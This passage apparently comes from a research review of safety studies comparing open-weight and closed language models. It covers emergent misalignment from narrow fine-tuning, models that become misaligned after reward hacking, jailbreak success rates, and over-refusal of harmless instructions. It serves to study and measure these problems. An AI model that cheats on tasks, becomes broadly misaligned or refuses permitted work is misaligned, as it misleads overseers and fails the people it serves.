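| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

Only two of the 12 showed the effect with both seeds, and three others showed it with only one. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset, so their results may also depend on the seed. The four models between 0.197 and 0.236 in their table are too close to rank.

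Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. The correlation comes mostly from models with more than 200 billion weights, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion. The results are compatible if size matters mainly above 70 billion weights, at least for insecure code. With reckless medical advice, all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became significantly misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

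Saved checkpoints also showed when misalignment appears during training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the trained skill. Early stopping did not work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier.

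Mixing in ordinary data can also hide the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was general chat, and only one of six versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B became significantly misaligned, at 18%. Researchers who want to study a misaligned model should therefore confirm that it is misaligned before basing further work on it.

### Looking inside the changed model

Researchers with both sets of weights can look for the internal change behind the behaviour. One way is to use the sparse autoencoders described earlier, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of recognisable features. In the simplest version, a list of numbers x from one point in the model becomes

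f = max(0, Ax + b), and x is approximately Df + c

Training adjusts A, b, D and c so that the approximation is close and most entries of f are zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of D is the direction in which that feature shifts the model's activity.

To compare the original model with the changed one, a researcher runs the same prompts through both and finds the features whose average strength changed most. The researcher then tests whether these features affect the models' answers by adding their directions to the original model's activity or subtracting them from the changed model's. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Misalignment training had strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single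 features in an aligned model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, and weakening features in misaligned models brought their rates of misaligned answers nearly back to the original levels.

#### How the tools favour some families

Published autoencoders draw researchers to the models that have them. Sets are available for Gemma 2, Llama 3.1-8B and, more recently, Gemma 3. A group can therefore check a finding about Gemma on Llama with fairly little effort, but it would have to train its own autoencoders for a model without a published set.

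Results also don't transfer directly between model families. Feature 10 in one autoencoder doesn't correspond to feature 10 in another, so researchers have to match features by the text that activates them or by their effect on the model's answers. Schreiber and Goldstein mention that a method for suppressing unwanted features during training similarly needs new autoencoders, and a person to interpret their features, for every model. Its developers had tried it on only two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B.

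If fine-tuning creates a direction that the autoencoder never learned, no feature will represent it and the comparison will miss it. The usual check of how well an autoencoder fits a fine-tuned model should therefore cover harmful answers as well as ordinary ones.

#### Directions that need no published tools

A simpler method works with any open-weight model. Researchers average the model's internal activations over misaligned answers, do the same for aligned answers, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a single direction that they can add to the model's activations or remove from them.

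Earlier work had found that misalignment directions were very similar across models trained on different data. Li and colleagues show that this similarity depends on the datasets. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. Researchers who claim to have found "the misalignment direction" therefore need to test it on data of a different format.

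Nadaf looked for the relevant directions before any harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a careful speaker. For each of four subjects, he took the four main directions of difference between the two conditions. He then removed directions found this way throughout harmful training, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing, so the choice of directions mattered.

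However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked most of the training's effect rather than only the spread of that behaviour to other subjects. The result shows that these directions matter, but not that they are specific to broad misalignment.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before pretraining

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text that activates their features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features respond to, but showing that such stories caused the features would require removing the stories from the training data and retraining the model.

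*Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines whether filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data can give an open-weight model safeguards that survive later tampering. Researchers doing such a study have to train the unfiltered comparison model themselves, because no downloadable model was trained identically except for the filtering.

A convincing design has at least three models with the same architecture, tokenizer, number of training tokens and, as far as possible, order of data:

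| Model | Pretraining data | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Everything | How much dangerous knowledge the model would have had |
| Filtered | Dangerous documents replaced with other text | The effect of the filter |
| Placebo | As many harmless documents on neighbouring subjects replaced | Whether removing any technical text has the same effect |

The replacement text keeps the amount of training equal. Researchers should test all three models on the dangerous subject, on related harmless subjects such as ordinary biology, and on a general test. If the filtered model does worse on ordinary biology too, the filter was too broad. If it still does well on the dangerous subject, the filter may have missed text that presents the same facts in another form. Searching for known documents is not enough, because a model can easily rewrite a research article as a lecture or an exam, as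 prompts in the appendix of *Deep Ignorance* illustrate.

Such studies are rare because they take so much compute. Training a model with seven billion weights on 500 billion tokens takes 2.1 × 10²² operations by the formula C = 6 × N × D, or about 16 months on four A100s running at 40% of peak speed. Training three would take four years, even without repeat runs to measure chance variation. A model with one billion weights can be trained on 50 billion tokens in about a week, but it will probably score near chance on a difficult multiple-choice test even without the filter. The filter would then seem to have no effect because the model had no knowledge to remove.

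Starting from an Olmo checkpoint and filtering only the later data is much cheaper, but it tests only the effect of that later filtering, since the model may already have learned the dangerous material from earlier data. For most groups, the realistic choice is to study filtered and unfiltered models that someone else has trained and released as a set.

### Does the result hold for frontier models?

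The argument for transfer is that large and small language models learn from similar text, by similar methods, and mostly with variants of the same architecture. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, a position paper from October 2025, argues that outsiders could develop safety tools more cheaply on small counterparts of closed models. Part of its evidence is that a small model's outputs can be useful for training a much larger one. This is weak support, because a small model can supply good training labels without sharing the larger model's faults. The proposal would still help address an important objection to transfer, that today's open-weight models differ from closed ones in data and training as well as size.

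In Costa and Vicente's experiment, training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four models, closed and open-weight, without a detectable loss of general knowledge. The sizes of the effects are harder to compare because OpenAI's interface changed all the weights of the GPT models, while the Qwen models were trained with LoRA, and the training method seems to matter. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that the training method affects whether Qwen2.5-32B uses the internal direction they had linked to misalignment.

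Schreiber and Goldstein used a finding from open-weight models to design a test on a closed one. In their open-weight checkpoints, misalignment tended to appear after the model learned the task, which suggests that gentler training should reduce it. They could not save checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. This is one of the better examples of transfer from open to closed models, because the result could have contradicted the prediction.

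There is some agreement about internal features too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and can make the model misaligned. The features that Vetter and colleagues found in open-weight models sound similar, but only OpenAI can examine GPT-4o's internal activity. Researchers also name features after reading examples, so similar names are weaker evidence than similar measurements.

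Findings from proprietary models have transferred less consistently to open-weight ones. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to replicate this with OLMo models of 7 and 32 billion weights. Some runs produced badly misaligned models, but others did not. A reader of their post noticed that a prompt inviting the model to cheat led to the highest average misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, although most of the rates were low and the error bars were wide.

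The closed models in these comparisons, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are well behind the best systems of late 2026, and only the developers of those systems can repeat the experiments on their weights. A harmful effect that appears in several small models is a good reason to look for it in larger ones, but its absence in small models is only weak evidence that larger ones are safe. Seven of Schreiber and Goldstein's open-weight models showed no consistent effect from insecure code, and anyone who had tested only those would have wrongly expected DeepSeek-V3.1 to be safe.

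A group with limited computing power can get some evidence of whether its results transfer to other models by running the experiment on three or more sizes from one family, with the same controls at each size. If the effect grows with size, results from the small models probably understate the effect in larger ones. If OpenAI or another developer offers fine-tuning, the group can also repeat the behavioural part of the experiment, including the harmless control, on a closed model. Claims about the closed model's internal mechanisms will remain predictions until the developer tests them.

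## Comparing safety and risk between models

Fine-tuning experiments compare a model with an altered copy of itself. Many other safety studies give the same test to dozens of released models and rank them. These models differ in size, age, developer and how users access them, so it is much harder to explain why one scores better than another.

### Seventy-two models in charge of a hospital robot

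In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a robot in a simulated patient room. Each model received a description of the room and of 11 things the robot can do, followed by one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore a sounding emergency alarm or to give patient A the medicine labelled for patient B. The model either wrote an action plan or refused. A response counted as a violation if the judge, GPT-5.4, decided it broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

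The median violation rate was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 proprietary ones. The two groups also differ in ways other than openness, so openness alone does not explain the 49-point gap.

Size and age both matter. For 45 of the open-weight models, Nakao and Takemoto fitted the equation

violation rate = 69.2 − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × date

where size (the logarithm of the number of weights) and release date are in standard deviations from the group's average. A model one standard deviation larger and newer than average has a predicted rate of 46%. At two standard deviations on both, the prediction is 22%, about the proprietary median, although few open-weight models are that far from the average. Once the equation included size and date, the model's family explained nothing more, but four families are too few to settle that.

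The equation covers only open-weight models, and developers of closed models don't publish the sizes of their models, so it cannot show whether a closed model of the same size and age would be safer. Age alone does not explain the gap, because closed models had lower violation rates throughout the period from January 2024 to April 2026, except for an old version of GPT-3.5, which had a rate of 93.3%.

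The mix of models also affects the median. Seventeen of the open-weight models were Llama models, which averaged 80.7%, and 14 were medical versions of other models in the study. With fewer Llama models, the open-weight median would very probably have been lower. The medical versions allow a better-controlled comparison because each has a general-purpose counterpart. Medical training lowered the violation rate in seven of the 14 pairs, which is no better than chance.

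Finally, Nakao and Takemoto ran the open-weight models themselves but reached the closed ones through their developers' interfaces, which may add filters and hidden instructions, so the credit assignment problem applies here too. One of their experiments suggests that hidden instructions would explain little of the gap. When they prompted the 17 worst models with two added reminders to behave responsibly, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%.

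A filter that blocks whole requests could affect a comparison more. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that produce images as well as text, distinguishes refusals by the system, which return an error or nothing, from refusals that the model writes. The open models in that study showed no sign of a working filter. GPT-5 produced harmful output less often than Gemini 2.5, but mostly because of refusals.

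### The search for matched models

A fairer study would pair each open-weight model with a closed model of the same age and capability. This is impossible for the best open-weight models because they trail the closed frontier by some months. Researchers have to choose between a more capable closed model released at the same time and an equally capable one released earlier.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has come closest to comparing the safety of similarly capable models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, had about the same hacking ability as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI also included Opus 4.6 in its security and safeguard tests. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, but the closed models were tested with their developers' filters switched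 on, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's servers without any. This is the right comparison for someone choosing between the models as supplied, but it does not show which developer trained its model to be safer.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the closed GPT-5.2, in the same software. Direct attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time on gpt-oss-120b, which was substantially less safe than GPT-5.2. The paper treats this as evidence of a general safety gap between open-weight and proprietary models, but one open-weight model is limited evidence for that conclusion.

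Generalizing from one open-weight model family to all of them is risky. One study of code written by language models found that GPT and Claude were closing the gap between code that works and code that is also secure, while Llama was not. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) later tested more families and found that every open-weight family had narrowed the gap by its newest generation on at least one measure. It concludes that openness does not determine how a family develops, and the earlier result was apparently specific to Llama.

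Matching models on ability matters more for some tests than for others. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions, the correlation between general ability and safety was only about 0.10, so ability explained about 1% of the variation in safety. Model size clearly mattered in the robot study.

### What to hold equal

| Condition | In the robot study | What remains uncertain |
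|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The same for all models | Developers of closed models may add their own |
| Filters | None on the open-weight models | Whether closed services blocked any requests |
| Reasoning mode | Off, except for Gemini Pro models, where it cannot be switched off | Whether reasoning models are safer in normal use |
| Judge | GPT-5.4 for every response, with 45 responses checked by hand | Whether it favours GPT models, since GPT models also wrote the instructions |
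| Refusal or inability | A harmless version of every instruction, to detect models that refuse everything | How often a model failed to produce a workable plan |

The same system prompt can affect different models very differently. The reminders in the robot study barely changed most models' behavior, but they raised one small medical model's refusal rate for harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%.

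Researchers who vary these conditions should change one at a time. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3 on its developer's service with reasoning and the filter on, and then on another company's service with both off. If the results differ, the cause could be the host, the reasoning or the filter. Testing each change separately against the first configuration would take four configurations instead of two.

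Even under equal conditions, a score may not measure the same thing in every model. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart and Botter (2026) examined HELM Safety, a widely used collection of safety tests. Three of its four datasets that might measure refusal of dangerous requests were saturated, so they could hardly separate current models. In the fourth, Stewart and Botter found questions on which models from different developers scored differently despite having the same overall tendency to refuse. A developer's rank can therefore depend on which questions the benchmark contains.

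### Refusal and inability

A model can fail to do harm because it refuses or because it is not good enough. If r is the share of harmful tasks it refuses and s its success rate on those it attempts, then

harm rate = (1 − r) × s

The table gives an invented example with 100 harmful tasks.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10 | 60 |
| Attempted | 90 | 40 |
| Success rate on attempted tasks | 20% | 90% |
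| Harmful tasks completed | 18 | 36 |

The weak model looks twice as safe, although it attempted more than twice as many harmful tasks. If better tools or further training raised its success rate from 20% to 90%, it would complete 81 of the 100 harmful tasks instead of 18. Researchers can detect this risk in advance by giving both models harmless tasks of the same difficulty. If a model succeeds on 20% of the harmless tasks and completes 18% of the harmful ones, it is evidently refusing very few.

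Researchers can also count refusals directly. *SafeArena* (2025), a test of models that operate websites, used a second model to flag refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of the plainly harmful tasks and Qwen-2-VL-72B almost none, which helps explain why Claude completed fewer. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about crime, examined why the small model Gemma-2B had low harm scores. Depending on the method of attack, 62.9% to 92.4% of its responses got the lowest score, which stands for a refusal. When an attack succeeded, Gemma-2B's answers were about as specific as those of larger models. Its low scores therefore probably came from refusals, unless the judge also gave the lowest score to useless answers.

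In the robot study, inability would have made small models look safer, but they had higher violation rates than large ones. Inability therefore cannot explain the effect of size and may have hidden part of it.

*SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents, labels safe refusals separately from runs where the agent was incapable. An agent that refuses gets no credit for safety if it had a clear safe way to finish the job. When the researchers relabelled 233 such runs as safe refusals, the harm rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8% and the ranking of the 13 models hardly changed. These figures imply that the harm rate excludes incapable runs, which were 12.5% of the total. Harmful runs were about 65% of all runs. The rule for failed runs therefore affects the headline figure more than the ranking.

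Evaluators can mistake a model's refusal for inability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI could not finish a hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing. CAISI reduces this problem by testing the abilities of closed models with their filters switched off.

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and sensitive biology. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked for working exploits without a stated bad purpose. These results are compatible if the model reacts mainly to how a request is worded. A refusal rate is hard to interpret without examples of the requests.

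### Open-weight models as the yardstick for added risk

Refusal rates matter less for the release of an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. It is more useful to compare the new model with the best open-weight models already available, because the added risk depends on how much more people could do with it than with those.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers both how the larger model's risks compare with those of other models and whether a malicious group could train it to what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. For the underlying study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to try to maximize its ability in biology and hacking. They compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3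 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. In biology it was slightly ahead of the other open-weight models, but on most tests one of them already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

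Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only OpenAI's own model, so their comparison probably exaggerates its lead over the others. This strengthens their conclusion, because even the exaggerated lead was small. The result still calls for caution because OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small training sets and simple tools may have left some ability undiscovered.

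### Government evaluations

CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, each with a different set of reference models.

| Published | Model evaluated | Main reference models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, three DeepSeek models | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
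| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar overall to GPT-5.2 |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 (hacking only) | GLM-5.2 and leading US models | Above GLM-5.2, well below the US models |

In the first evaluation, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training), compared with 8% for the US reference models. The 8% figure pools the US models, so the comparison does not separate the effect of openness from that of the developer. A comparison with gpt-oss alone would be more informative about safety training, because both it and the DeepSeek model can be run outside a hosted service.

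CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking shows that the strongest open-weight reference model can differ from one test to another. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, while gpt-oss, the best of the earlier open-weight models in the table, scored 42.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%.

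Critics can point to the political setting of the first evaluation. In the announcement, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Winsome Marketing objects in a blog post that outsiders cannot easily verify results from custom benchmarks, and that the report does not specify which political narratives it tested. A marketing firm is not much of an authority on this subject, but its point about verification is correct.

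DeepSeek's own figures are a more substantial challenge, because they put V4 Pro level with models released about two months earlier, not eight. CAISI (2026) replies that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and first reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test to rule out errors in its set-up. On that test, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 91%. On PortBench, a private programming test, they scored 44% and 60%. Keeping a test private protects it from contamination, but it also prevents DeepSeek or anyone else from checking the result.

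CAISI combines its benchmarks with a model from educational testing. A language model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scores 800 and Opus 4.6 scores 999, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time. The formula assumes one number describes a model's ability on every task. But the two models are nearly level in science and far apart on PortBench, so the size of the overall gap depends on the mix of benchmarks.

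### The objection that the yardstick rises

If each release only has to stay close to the best existing model, small increases in risk can add up with no limit on the total. For example, if developers accept an increase of up to five points on some measure of dangerous ability, and the highest-scoring open-weight model scores 30, the highest score could reach 50 after four releases without any of them breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

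UK AISI and CAISI have already made a similar comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can develop an attack from a known flaw, they measured 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3, which was released a month later. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 completed 11 of 32 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. The next developer could compare its model with Kimi K3.

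Defenders of the relative test reply that its baseline rises because the risk has already risen. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so withholding an equally capable model prevents little harm. This argument is convincing for a model that is no more capable than existing ones, but not for one that is slightly more capable. The relative test therefore needs a fixed limit beside it, as in OpenAI's two questions. Evaluators can also measure uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using a model compared with working without it. The baseline is then people working without the model, which does not change when a new model comes out. NIST, which houses CAISI, is accepting comments on its draft guidance for evaluating uplift until February 2027.

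Open-weight models also serve as a baseline in arguments about closed models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a newsletter essay, approvingly quotes the investor David Sacks as saying that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble. This argument overlooks that a model can accept a task without being good at it. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit tasks, but it scored 21% on the full benchmark in that evaluation, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8. Removing the limits on Opus 4.8 would give attackers a better tool than GLM-5.2, which they can already download.

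### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Safety measures can also change the ability that later studies use as a baseline. Moonshot noticed that Kimi's hacking skills grew as the company scaled up later training, and traced this to security material in the mid-training data and reinforcement learning tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company removed that material from both stages for the October 2026 release but kept general programming tasks. Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the material, using an internal test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws.

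*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for three possible reference models. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks.

| Reference model | Its score | Lead of the released model, in points | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | −9.5 | Effect of removing the material |
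| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | −4.7 | Advance over what people can already download |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | +47.7 | Progress since the previous version |

The model was behind DeepSeek's on added risk, but it would have been ahead without the cuts.

However, the evidence for this is weak. All four scores are multiples of 1/21 (17, 19, 18 and 7 out of 21), so the test probably has only 21 tasks. The model would then have solved two fewer tasks after the cuts. Even if the two versions had the same result on every other task, a difference of two would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The gain of ten tasks over Kimi K3 is much too large to be due to chance.

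Moonshot instead justifies the release on the grounds that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check this because the test is internal. The comparison also understates the open model's relative risk, because developers of closed models can add filters or withdraw access after release.

The cuts make Kimi K3.1 Pro an unusual starting point for later research. If a group trains it on security tasks and its score rises by ten points, the training may only have restored what Moonshot removed. The right reference model for that experiment would be the version without the cuts, which Moonshot has not released. A study of the model's worst-case risk should still include such training, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, because an attacker could do the same.
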